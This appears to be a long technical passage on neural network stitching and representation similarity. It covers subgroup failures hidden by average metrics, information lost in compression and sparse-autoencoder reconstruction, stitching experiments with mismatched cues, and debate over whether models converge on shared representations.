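In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) gave the problem its name in medicine. Hidden stratification means that a labelled class contains unlabelled subsets, and that a model may do much worse on some of them. One network in their study found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures in X-rays. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by type, which showed that the network had found 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures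 and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. The 90.0% figure reflects about four missed fractures and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 75% to 97%.

They found a more dangerous failure in a set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A network detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with an AUROC of 0.87. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall score came mostly from patients who had already been diagnosed and treated.

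Common subgroups can also fail. On limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", a network had an AUROC of 0.91 overall. Its AUROC was 0.98 on images with metal hardware (11% of the abnormal cases) but only 0.76 on degenerative joint disease (43%). Hardware is easy to see, while the signs of joint disease are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of joint disease cases as abnormal.

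Sagawa and colleagues built groups from a label and an irrelevant feature that usually accompanies it, such as a waterbird and a background of water. With ordinary training, their networks did well on average and badly on the worst group, which need not be the smallest:

| Task | Smallest group in the training data | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 56 waterbirds on land, out of 4,795 images | 97.3% | 60.0% |
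| Blond or dark hair | 1,387 blond men, out of 162,770 images | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 1,521 implied sentences with a negation, out of 206,175 pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% |

These networks had fitted even the worst group's training examples almost perfectly, so only new data exposed the failure. Engineers who audit a stitching layer therefore need rare cases that they did not use to fit it.

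*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) studied pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero, and quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision. The researchers trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 75.87%, but the change on 170 of the 1,000 classes differed significantly from the overall change. About 50 classes would pass their 5% significance threshold by chance, so 170 is well above chance, while the 58 classes they found after mild quantization to 16 bits are weak evidence of uneven harm.

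They also looked for individual images on which the networks' most common answer changed after pruning. With 90% of the weights removed, it changed for about 10% of test images. Many of these images were already hard before pruning, so the networks never reliably had some of the knowledge that pruning appears to erase. Unpruned networks classified only 39.81% of a sample of these images correctly, compared with 76.75% of the whole test set. People who reviewed the images judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of them, compared with 9% of other images.

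### What compression and reconstruction lose

Quantizing activations replaces each activation vector with a nearby one, as a stitching layer fitted by direct matching does when its fit is close but imperfect. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) rounded the activations of four language models to four bits and asked each model 2,000 factual questions. At the best settings, perplexity (the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token) rose by 6–16%, while accuracy on the questions fell by 10–23%.

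The losses fell mainly on obscure facts. Of the questions a model had answered correctly before rounding, it got 43–51% of those that none of the other three models could answer wrong after rounding, but only 6–9% of those that all three could answer (19% for the weakest model). The difference remained when Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared questions on which the models had been equally confident.

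Another test replaced the rounding error in Llama-3.2-3B with random noise of the same total power. Perplexity was almost the same, at 8.94 with the noise and 8.84 with the real rounding error. But with the noise, the model got 506 of the 777 questions it had previously answered correctly wrong, compared with 227 with the rounding error. An engineer who chose between two stitching layers by average loss alone could miss a difference of this size.

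Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested whether 27 quantized language models could still define 429 rare English words. At the lowest precision, perplexity rose by 44.7% in one model and 47.6% in another, yet the first lost 3.6% of its correct definitions and the second lost 43.6%. Among models with fewer than two billion parameters, definitions of rare words got worse by more than those of 100 common control words in all eight cases, significantly in six. When asked to define "dirge", one of these models no longer recognised it as an English word, but it still used the word in every sentence it was asked to write, including one about taking "a dirge through Europe". A test that only checked whether the word appeared would have passed this model. Few engineers would call a 45% rise in perplexity a good average, however, so these results mainly show that perplexity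 is a poor guide to how much a model has lost.

Other measurements show the opposite pattern. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models with eight or nine billion parameters. On one set of factual questions, the models lost proportionally more of what they knew about popular subjects than about obscure ones. The gap was small for most four-bit quantization and large for some kinds of pruning, and the pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions. Singh and colleagues point out that Wu's team measured the popularity of subjects rather than the frequency of words, and used models large enough to keep most rare words too. The result may also depend on how Wu and colleagues measure loss. They divide accuracy after compression by accuracy before it, so newly correct answers offset lost ones, and a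 few lucky answers count for more where the model knew little to begin with. Either way, an engineer can't predict from rarity alone which distinctions a map will lose.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, examined the network's internal activations instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that describes activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands, then rebuilds the activations from them. Duan rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B to seven bits and applied the same SAE before and after. Perplexity improved by 5.6%, but 18.7% of the features no longer closely followed their original pattern. Most of that damage was mild, and no feature's correlation with its original pattern fell below 0.5.

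Rarer features were not more fragile once Duan controlled for how strongly they activated. But the analysis excluded features active on fewer than 0.1% of tokens, so it would have left out a feature that responded only to people on the floor, in one frame out of 10,000.

An SAE is itself a learned map from a network's activations back to the same space. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained linear probes to detect harmful requests to a language model. Probes on the original activations were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of request, but probes on the rebuilt activations did significantly worse on these. This suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

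Better reconstruction may not fix failures on rare cases. Subhash and Josh report tests on 113 classification tasks, some with very few examples of one class, in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. Newer SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, but probes on their features did not detect concepts noticeably better. These probes used only 16 or 128 features, so that limit, rather than lost information, may partly explain their weakness.

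Soft label matching is a form of distillation in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher* (2025) describes how a teacher trained on unbalanced data gives common classes too much probability, and its student then does worse on rare ones. A stitching layer fitted to the receiver's probabilities could pick up the same bias. Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that distillation papers usually report how much of the teacher's main score the student kept, and leave the student's behaviour on subgroups to specialised studies.

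A search found no stitching studies that report results for rare subgroups. Mai and colleagues compare joined networks with their controls by overall performance, and *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) compares two ways of training stitches the same way. Data suitable for a subgroup audit already exist. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched networks that recognise 40 attributes of celebrity faces, and labels of that kind could also identify small groups such as blond men. Until someone runs such an audit, the evidence that stitching layers lose rare distinctions in practice is indirect.

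### Finding where the distinction was lost

If the transferred probe misses fallen workers, B or the map may have merged them with the overalls. The difference may also reach A's side in a form that the old probe, or A's later layers, can't use.

To tell these apart, the engineers can test the same labelled frames at each stage. They train one new probe on B's activations and another on the mapped activations, using the same training frames. They also run the old probe on the mapped activations and on A's own activations. They score all the probes on frames that they didn't use to fit the map or train the new probes.

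| New probe on B | New probe after mapping | Old probe after mapping | Old probe on A | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | B does not encode the distinction in a linear form at this layer |
| Works | Fails | Fails | Works | The map dropped the distinction |
| Works | Works | Fails | Works | The map kept the distinction, but not where the old probe reads it |
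| Works | Works | Fails | Fails | The old probe never drew the distinction correctly |

In the last case, the engineers can train a new probe on A's activations to find out whether A encodes the distinction. If it doesn't, A's later layers never learned to use it, and a better map into A won't help.

By the earlier formula for a transferred probe, every linear probe on the mapped activations is also a linear probe on B, so the best probe after mapping can't beat the best probe on B. If the map's matrix $W$ is invertible, the two best probes are equally good. A real gap between them means $W$ has removed a direction, or shrunk it so far that a probe trained with a penalty on large coefficients ignores it.

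AUROC alone can hide a failure here. In the earlier ridge regression example, the mapped coordinate for a person on the floor rose only slightly and stayed well below the old probe's threshold. If the probe uses only this coordinate, its AUROC is 1 because it still scores every fallen worker above every empty floor, but it never raises the alarm. The engineers should also record how often the alarm sounds at the threshold they intend to use. In this example, they could repair the probe by lowering the threshold.

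A failed probe on B is weaker evidence than a successful one. A new probe trained on few examples of fallen workers can fail on new frames even if B encodes the distinction well, and so can a stitching map. B may also encode the distinction non-linearly. An affine map couldn't make that encoding linear, although a later layer of B might. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

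The comparison would have been useful for the chest X-rays, because Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured the network's answers, which can't show whether it failed to represent an untreated collapsed lung or represented it and relied on the drain anyway. The Google DeepMind experiment includes two of the measurements, one before the map and one after. Because the probes worked well on the original activations, the drop in their performance after reconstruction suggests that the SAE caused the failure, not the language model.

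### Groups that nobody has labelled

Like the worst-group objective, an audit by label covers only the groups someone has listed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that the list depends on what its author understands, and that new treatments can make it obsolete. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that failing groups in medical imaging often don't match the information hospitals record. A listed group may also contain smaller groups. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one method's worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the make-up of the minority group changed.

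Small groups also give imprecise results. Wu and colleagues measured how often a pruned language model preferred stereotyped answers. For sentences about secretaries, the rate fell by 53.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.1 to 77.7), while the overall rate fell by 2.2. They reported this occupation because its change was so large, but the largest of many noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the true change. If an auditor tests 40 groups in which nothing has changed, about two will appear to have changed at the usual 5% level. A surprising result for one group therefore needs a second test on new cases.

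Some methods search for failing groups automatically. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the activations just before the network's output, then compared clusters with high and low error rates. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a radiologist who looked at both would probably have noticed the difference. The method failed on the limb X-rays, where the two clusters had similar proportions of images with hardware (29% and 26%) and joint disease (12% and 8%).

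Clustering a network's activations may not separate the failing group, because training tends to make networks ignore variation that seems irrelevant to their task (*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, 2026). If B has merged fallen workers with dropped overalls, clustering B's activations won't separate them. The engineers would do better to cluster A's activations, where the old probe could tell the two apart, and look for clusters where the transferred probe's outputs differ from the old probe's.

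The engineers can also skip the clusters and compare the old and new systems frame by frame, much as Hooker and colleagues compared networks before and after pruning. They run both systems on the same unlabeled footage and review only the frames where one raises an alarm and the other doesn't. A million frames would include about 100 with a person on the floor, and the review would include any of these that only the old system flagged, but not frames that both systems get wrong. If the pruning results are a guide, many of the frames under review will be ones that people also find hard to judge.

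## Controlled experiments: networks that use different cues still fit together

Suppose network A recognises people by their outline and network B by the colour of their high-visibility clothing. In ordinary footage everyone wears that clothing, so both networks are nearly always right, and a map from B to A can fit very well. The overalls on the floor have the colour but not the outline, so the networks will disagree about them. The engineers would struggle to discover this in advance, because nobody knows exactly which cues, or features of the input, a trained network uses.

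In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing the cues they trained their networks to use. Two of them had already made the argument in a shorter workshop paper, *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Smith and Marcu, 2024).

### Colour and shape

They started from MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, and gave every image a coloured background. In the main dataset the colour depends on the digit. Every 0 has a red background, every 1 a green one, and so on, so a network can find the right label from either cue. To control which cue a network learned, the researchers trained it on an altered version of the data:

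- The digit network learned from digits on random backgrounds, with labels that followed the digit.
- The colour network learned from the same kind of image, with labels that followed the background.
- The colour-only network learned from plain coloured squares with no digit.

On the main dataset, the digit network scored 97.8% and the colour network 100%. These scores alone do not show that the two networks use different cues.

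Smith and colleagues then joined the networks at five points in ResNet-18. They fitted the map to the correct labels on the main dataset, and called two networks compatible if the joined network did at least as well as the receiver alone. The colour network was compatible with the digit network as receiver at all five points. At the first point, the joined network scored 99.9%. The colour-only network reached the same score there, although its training images contained no digits.

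Stitching also worked in the opposite direction. With the digit network as sender and the colour network as receiver, the joined network scored 100% at the first join. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* requires good stitches in both directions for two representations to hold the same information about a task. These two representations do hold the same information about this task, which doesn't distinguish colour from shape because the two always occur together in the main dataset.

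The result did not depend on an unusually flexible map. With no penalty on the map's coefficients, accuracy stayed above 99% at every join. A penalty strong enough to spoil some of these stitches also spoiled stitches between the colour network and itself. Architecture mattered more. In a small network modelled on LeNet, an early image classifier, the colour sender reached only 77% at the first two joins, against 88% for the receiver alone, but 97–98% at the last two.

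### Taking the digit away

The colour network answers by colour, but its activations may still contain the digit's shape, which the map could have passed on to the receiver. That would explain these results, and stitching would have correctly detected information that both networks hold.

To rule this out, Smith and colleagues fitted and tested the map on plain coloured squares instead of digits. The sender was a colour-only network, and the receiver had learned from greyscale digits. The receiver scored 99.0% on its own digits, and the joined network scored 100% on the squares at every join. Since the squares contain nothing that resembles a digit, the map must have turned "red" into activations that the receiver's later layers classify as a 0.

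However, an untrained sender also scored 100% at every join. Ten flat colours are so easy to tell apart that even random layers keep them separate, and a linear probe on an untrained ResNet-18 classified them perfectly at every layer. The coloured squares are therefore a bad test of what a sender has learned, by the standard of Bansal and colleagues' untrained-sender check.

Smith and colleagues reply that Bansal's team never required this check for comparing networks. They think the untrained senders strengthen the argument by showing that a stitch can succeed whatever produced the differences between classes. That is a fair conclusion about accuracy alone. But a researcher who ran the check would have seen a warning sign, both here and in the first experiment, where untrained senders also beat the digit network's own score, though by less than trained ones did.

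### Photographs, birdsong and noise

Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-50, a larger image classifier. The table gives the percentage of test cases where the joined network's top answer was correct. The baseline is the receiver's accuracy without a stitch, measured on its own task in every row except the first.

| Sender and receiver | Join 1 | Join 2 | Join 3 | Join 4 | Join 5 | Before classifier | Baseline |
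|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized ImageNet | 58.39 | 58.61 | 61.53 | 65.31 | 70.43 | 74.34 | 60.18 |
| Stylized ImageNet into ImageNet | 10.61 | 11.23 | 17.60 | 30.26 | 45.45 | 49.17 | 76.13 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) into birdsong | 15.40 | 19.00 | 25.00 | 46.20 | 75.60 | 88.40 | 77.98 |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.77 | 4.11 | 96.59 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.13 |

The noise experiment replaces the sender's activations with random noise. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the researchers drew one random vector, made a cluster of copies with small random changes, and gave these to the map. From the third join onwards, the map and the receiver together classified the noise more accurately than the receiver classifies photographs, although the noise contains no information about the world, only about which cluster each vector came from.

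The birdsong network classifies spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, into ten kinds of bird. Its sender was an ImageNet network, and the researchers paired ten classes of photograph with the ten birds. When joined just before the final classifier, the two networks assigned photographs to their paired birds more accurately than the birdsong network recognises real songs. At the first join, they did little better than the 10% expected from guessing.

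The Stylized ImageNet pairs are the closest natural equivalent to the contrast between colour and shape. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture. Stylized ImageNet alters the same photographs so that local texture no longer predicts the class, and a network trained on it has to use shape. The ordinary network worked as a sender from the third join onwards, but the Stylized network failed as a sender at every join. This failure is weak evidence that stitching can detect a difference in cues, because stylized images are harder to classify. The Stylized network alone classifies only 56.18% of them correctly, so a joined network that depends on its early layers could hardly have reached 76.13%.

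### The same network with the wrong labels

In another test, Smith and colleagues cut a network trained on greyscale digits in two and joined it back to itself. They fitted the map between the halves with every label moved up by one, so the joined network had to call a 0 a 1. For joins at later layers, its accuracy on the shifted labels was about the same as the original network's on the correct labels, at 99%. For joins at early layers, it always lost some accuracy. They tried the other shifts on one network and got similar results.

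This experiment is the most directly relevant to moving a specification between networks. The sender and receiver are identical, so the correct translation is to change nothing. Yet a map that gets every digit wrong still passes the stitching test. As in the earlier argument about clusters, the labels used to fit the map determined the order, rather than the networks.

Smith and colleagues also tried autoencoders, which do not output class labels. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (here 128) and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the list. They joined an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained on handwritten digits, and fitted the map between them in two ways. In the first, they paired each kind of clothing with a digit, such as bags with 0 and coats with 1, and then paired images at random within each class. In the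 second, they ignored the classes and matched the two sets of compressed images one to one to minimize the total distance between partners.

Both maps turned pictures of clothes into recognisable digits, and so did maps from an encoder trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. The class-based maps gave blurrier digits, probably because random pairing trained them to produce an average of each class. The researchers judged these results by eye, and all the maps had been trained to produce digits. The results show that a decoder can produce normal-looking output from an input that represents something else, but they don't measure how accurately it does so.

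### Are separate clusters enough?

Smith and colleagues think most of their stitches worked because the sender's activations formed well-separated clusters. The map only has to move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the desired answer, regardless of what the clusters were originally based on.

They tested this by spreading out the noise clusters. The main experiments used a cluster radius of 0.1; here, they increased it from 0.5 to 1.0 at one join in ResNet-18. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0% with a digit receiver and from 99.8% to 96.6% with a colour-only receiver. The drop is in the predicted direction, but it is small and comes from one network of each kind. It does not show how much clustering contributes to the success of ordinary stitches.

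The noise results at early joins also show that separation is not always enough for high accuracy. The researchers made the noise the same way for every join, yet accuracy in the ImageNet receiver was below 5% at the first two. They suspect longer training might have helped. They suggest that similar trouble in another architecture arose because the map had too little freedom. The map applies the same matrix at every position in the image, so it can mix channels but can't rearrange positions, and early layers have many positions and few channels.

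A successful stitch may therefore be less likely to mislead at an early join than at a late one. But Mai and colleagues found that an ordinary fitting method can fail at early joins on networks that stitch well with a better method, so a failure there is hard to interpret.

### Do networks converge on the same picture of the world?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers a different explanation of why networks fit together. It proposes that capable networks, even when trained on different data for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If this is right, many stitches succeed because both networks represent the same things.

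Stitching is only a small part of the evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis". The paper compares 78 vision models by nearest-neighbour overlap, which measures how much two models agree on which images are closest to a given image. Models that did well on more tasks shared more neighbours with each other. In a similar comparison using pictures and their captions, better language models overlapped more with vision models. The paper also cites similarities between networks and brains, and text models that other researchers stitched together without training a map between them.

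They also give a mathematical argument. Consider a network that learns to tell observations that occur together from random pairs. In their idealised world, the best such network gives observations $a$ and $b$ vectors whose dot product is

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + \text{constant}.$$

The first term depends only on how often the two occur together. If every event in the world had exactly one picture and one description, a network trained on pictures and another trained on text would learn the same dot products.

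Real observations don't meet this condition. A camera gives the same picture whether or not a worker is completely hidden behind a pallet. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that observations lose information and that systems built for one narrow purpose might not converge. The highest overlap they found between language and vision models was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open how to interpret it.

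Smith and colleagues argue that successful stitching is not evidence for convergence, because a shared model of reality cannot explain why photographs fit a birdsong network or why random noise fits an ImageNet network. They don't claim to refute the hypothesis, but evidence of convergence has to come from methods that could not have matched arbitrary clusters.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a system that learns to translate the vectors of one text model into those of another without any examples of the same text in both. When it translated from one model into two others, its output was closest to the vector of the correct text in 99% of cases for one and 95% for the other. The system had no labels or pairs to show which clusters corresponded, so the models must arrange texts in similar ways.

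The same results show that vectors can have a high average similarity to the correct ones and still fail to identify the correct text. For the second of these translations, a simpler method produced vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the correct ones, close to the new system's 0.87, but the simpler method picked out the correct text in about 0% of cases.

In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) studied models that place images and text in one space, such as CLIP and SigLIP. They fitted an orthogonal map between two such models using images alone, and the same map aligned the models' text vectors after centring. A map fitted on 10 to 15 pet classes worked nearly as well on the remaining classes, and it carried over to a different set of images. Less constrained linear and non-linear maps fitted the images more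 closely but transferred worse to text.

A map that only matched labelled clusters would not be expected to put unseen classes in the right places. The engineers could run a similar test by leaving a known distinction out of the fitting data and checking whether the map preserves it. The evidence is limited, however, because Gupta and colleagues mostly tested whether the map preserved classes, and all their models learned by matching images with text, the kind of training for which their theory predicts an orthogonal map.

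Other studies found less convergence than Huh and colleagues had reported. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shuffled the captions to see how similar two models would look by chance. Chance similarity was higher for wider models. It was also higher for deeper ones, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. After correction for chance similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centered kernel alignment, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. The paper concludes that models increasingly agree on which examples are close to one another, but not on the distances.

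Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the neighbour overlap in *Back into Plato's Cave*. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 pictures and captions, but 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. The overlap stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten. They attributed this to the models agreeing on broad categories but arranging the examples within them differently. In a small collection, a car's ten nearest neighbours may just be the only other vehicles.

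*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found agreement beyond close neighbours. It linked all the examples in each model into a tree with the shortest possible total length, and more capable models had more links in common. The trend was weaker when the lengths of the links also had to match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) then showed that about 88% of the shared links join an example to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to the earlier measure.

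Shi and colleagues argue that these studies disagree mainly because their tests differ in strictness. The fall Koepke's team found results at least partly from looking at ever shorter distances, and the correction Gröger's team used can itself remove a trend when applied to the best match among many layers. Shi and colleagues consider it an open question whether models converge on the same overall geometry.

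The most pessimistic of these findings may not apply to the factory, since A and B both process camera images, and Koepke and colleagues found much better agreement between two vision models than between vision and language models. On one measure, the rank correlation between the models' distances, vision models from different families reached about 0.82, while pairs of vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the level for vision models. Still, the worker and the overalls differ in fine detail, where agreement is weakest. A linear probe with a fixed threshold also depends on distances, so it could fail even if every image had the same neighbours in A and B.

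### What survives the objections

Engineers who move a probe between networks would fit the map on the same kind of data as the probe. The experiments with coloured squares, noise, birdsong, shifted labels and autoencoders instead required the receiver to produce outputs for inputs it was never trained on, or outputs it was trained not to produce. They show that a low loss does not by itself establish shared meaning, but they do not show that it would mislead engineers who chose their data sensibly.

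This objection doesn't apply to the first colour and shape experiment, because both networks already solved the task on which the researchers fitted the map. It also doesn't apply to the ordinary ImageNet sender joined to the Stylized receiver, since both networks had learned the same classes. But in these cases the sender may have passed on the cue that the receiver uses. Even untrained layers of ResNet-18 preserve enough shape information for a linear probe to classify 83–98% of greyscale digits correctly. The experiment with coloured squares rules out this possibility only by changing the task, so none of these experiments rules out both explanations.

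Running the joined network on images where colour and digit disagree would show which cue it uses. Athanasiadis and colleagues accept that stitching makes networks that use different cues look alike, and their later method distinguishes such networks by accounting for the input changes that each one ignores.

A second dispute concerns the baseline. Bansal and colleagues compared the joined network with the receiver on the data used for stitching. This baseline is very low when the receiver was trained for something else. The birdsong network, for example, classifies only 6.59% of the ImageNet photographs as the pairing requires, and every join does better than that. Smith and colleagues therefore used the receiver's accuracy on its own task as their main baseline. With that baseline, the birdsong result holds only at the join immediately before the classifier, and the noise result only from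 the third join onwards. The colour and shape result doesn't depend on which baseline is used.

The colour-only sender also passes the stricter control that Mai and colleagues used, at least at the first join, where the digit network scored 99.5% when joined to itself and 99.9% when the colour-only network was joined to it. The self-joined score was higher than the unmodified network's 97.8%, so the map does more than translate. A high stitching score therefore doesn't show that the sender is better. At the first join, the digit and colour-only networks each improved on the other's score when used as the sender.

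The hardest objection to answer is that ten flat colours may have little to do with the cues a large model uses. Texture and shape are more realistic, but the evidence for them is one pair of networks that fits in one direction. The noise result shows that a large receiver can give a misleadingly good fit, but not that it would do so with a large trained sender. Mai and colleagues joined much larger vision models, but nobody knows which cues those models use, so a good fit between them can't settle the question.

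Evidence from large language models is less direct because it comes from a similarity index rather than stitching. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports that their representations are most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with a centered kernel alignment of 0.864 against 0.612, though part of the higher figure may be chance similarity of the kind Gröger and colleagues measured. These results suggest that large models can have similar representations for reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

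## Consistency checks: matching layers and detecting unnatural activations

Researchers usually can't check a similarity score against the truth, because nobody knows how similar two large trained networks are. In a few cases, though, the right answer is fairly clear. A layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer of the same network. If researchers train the same architecture twice from different random weights, the fifth layer of one network should resemble the other network's fifth layer more than its second or ninth.

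Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed checking whether a similarity measure can match corresponding layers in networks with the same architecture. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier and counted how often each measure gave a layer its highest score with the corresponding layer in another copy. Centered kernel alignment did so 99.3% of the time. A score based on linear regression, which is close to direct matching, did so 45.4% of the time, and several scores based on correlations did so about 15% of the time or less. Later checks include those in *ReSi* (2024), which tests whether similarity falls as layers get further apart and whether a measure can distinguish models that rely on different features.

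### Distant layers that fit together

Hernandez and colleagues found the first sign that stitching would do badly on such checks. They trained 16 small residual networks, with 10 to 18 layers, to sort photographs into ten classes, and joined every block of each sender to every block of each receiver. A sender layer fitted nearly every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, although they had expected it to fit only one or two at a similar depth. These joined networks reached nearly 90% accuracy, compared with just over 90% for the original networks.

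One explanation for low stitching loss from a late sender layer is that the classifier gradually discards everything except the class. This is harmless, because the layer still holds all the information the task needs and the map only has to pass it on. The other explanation, which Hernandez and colleagues named the hacking hypothesis, is that the map produces unrealistic activations that still lead the receiver to the right answer.

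To test the hacking hypothesis, the researchers fitted a second set of maps by direct matching and measured how far each map's output was from the receiver's own activations. The outputs of the maps trained on labels were usually further away, but not by the many orders of magnitude the researchers had predicted, so the test was inconclusive.

Even if the harmless explanation is correct, the high scores show only that the sender contains the information the task requires, not that the two layers represent images in the same way.

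### Layers that do not match themselves

Balogh and Jelasity ran both checks on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti). All 20 had learned to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. The researchers stitched between all 8 blocks in the ResNets and between all 12 in the transformers, both within each network and between twins. They computed every map by direct matching on 100 images. For task loss matching, they then trained the map on the labels for 30 passes through the data.

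The table shows how often each method gave its highest score to the correct layer. Direct matching appears twice because one can score it by the joined network's accuracy or by the distance between activations at the join.

| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Twin networks, ResNet-18 | Twin networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
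| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Centered kernel alignment | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

With task loss matching, a layer was its own best match in only 51 of 80 cases for the ResNets and 29 of 120 for the transformers. Direct matching got every case right, though this is less impressive than it looks because the identity map joins a layer to itself with no error. But task loss matching also started from the identity map, and training on the labels moved it away from that solution.

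Many of the joined networks were about as accurate as the original, so very small differences in accuracy may have decided which layer ranked first. This makes the failure less severe, but it also means that a high score can't distinguish a layer from a distant one in the same network.

Every method did poorly on twin transformers. Both kinds of stitching did little better than guessing when scored by accuracy, and even centered kernel alignment found the right layer only about a third of the time. The poor results may therefore have more to do with transformers than with stitching. The check within a single network is better evidence because the correct answer there is not in dispute.

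### Detecting activations the receiver never produces

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task loss matching feeds the receiver off-distribution activations, which is the hacking hypothesis in other words. To find out, they built a detector that uses a quantity called energy. If a classifier gives activations $a$ the scores $z_1(a), \dots, z_C(a)$ for its $C$ classes, their energy is

$$E(a) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j(a)}.$$

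When one class scores 25 and the other nine score 0, the energy is about −25. When all ten score 0, it is about −2.3. Low energy therefore means that at least one class has a high score. For each receiver layer, they built and used the detector as follows:

1. They ran ordinary images through the receiver and recorded the activations at that layer.
2. They trained a separate network to classify the images from those activations.
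3. They recorded the receiver's activations on images from an unrelated collection of 300,000.
4. They trained the separate network further, with a penalty whenever ordinary activations had an energy above −25 or unrelated ones had an energy below −7.
5. They computed the energy of the stitching layer's output and of the receiver's own activations, and measured with AUROC how well energy separated the two.

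With task loss matching, the AUROC was close to 1, which means complete separation, for most pairs of layers, even though most of the joined networks were highly accurate. The main exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their twins. In the transformers and the later ResNet layers, the mapped activations were often off-distribution even when the two layers corresponded. With direct matching, the mapped activations looked unnatural only where accuracy was low. To rule out resizing as the cause, Balogh and Jelasity also built a ResNet whose layers all had the same spatial dimensions, and they found the same pattern.

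Minimizing the task loss can push the map's outputs outside the receiver's natural range of activations. For a two-class classifier, the cross-entropy is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. This loss is 0.049 when $m = 3$ and 0.0025 when $m = 6$, so a map that stretches the activations enough to double $m$ from 3 to 6 cuts the loss about twentyfold without changing any answers. The receiver's later layers will compute an output for any activations they are given, and the loss does not penalize activations unlike the receiver's own.

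Csiszárik and colleagues observed the drift during training. They started from the least-squares map to the receiver's activations, so any change to the map had to move its output further from them. As the cross-entropy fell, the mapped activations explained less of the variance in the receiver's activations.

Soft label matching removes part of this incentive, because it penalises outputs that are more confident than the receiver's. But many activations can produce the same probabilities. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) points out that a successful map needs only a small set of activations sufficient for each behaviour, and can leave out the receiver's natural variation. The map may also use directions in the sender that don't affect the sender's own behaviour.

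The factory engineers need the natural variation in A's activations because their old probe uses it to tell whether a person is standing or lying down. Suppose they fit the map from B to A by task loss matching, with labels such as "forklift" and "person". The map could replace all the different ways that A represents people with one strong "person" signal. A's later layers would still give the right label, but the probe could no longer tell the two postures apart. Even if the difference survived, the probe's threshold may be wrong for stretched activations, because the engineers set it on A's natural ones.

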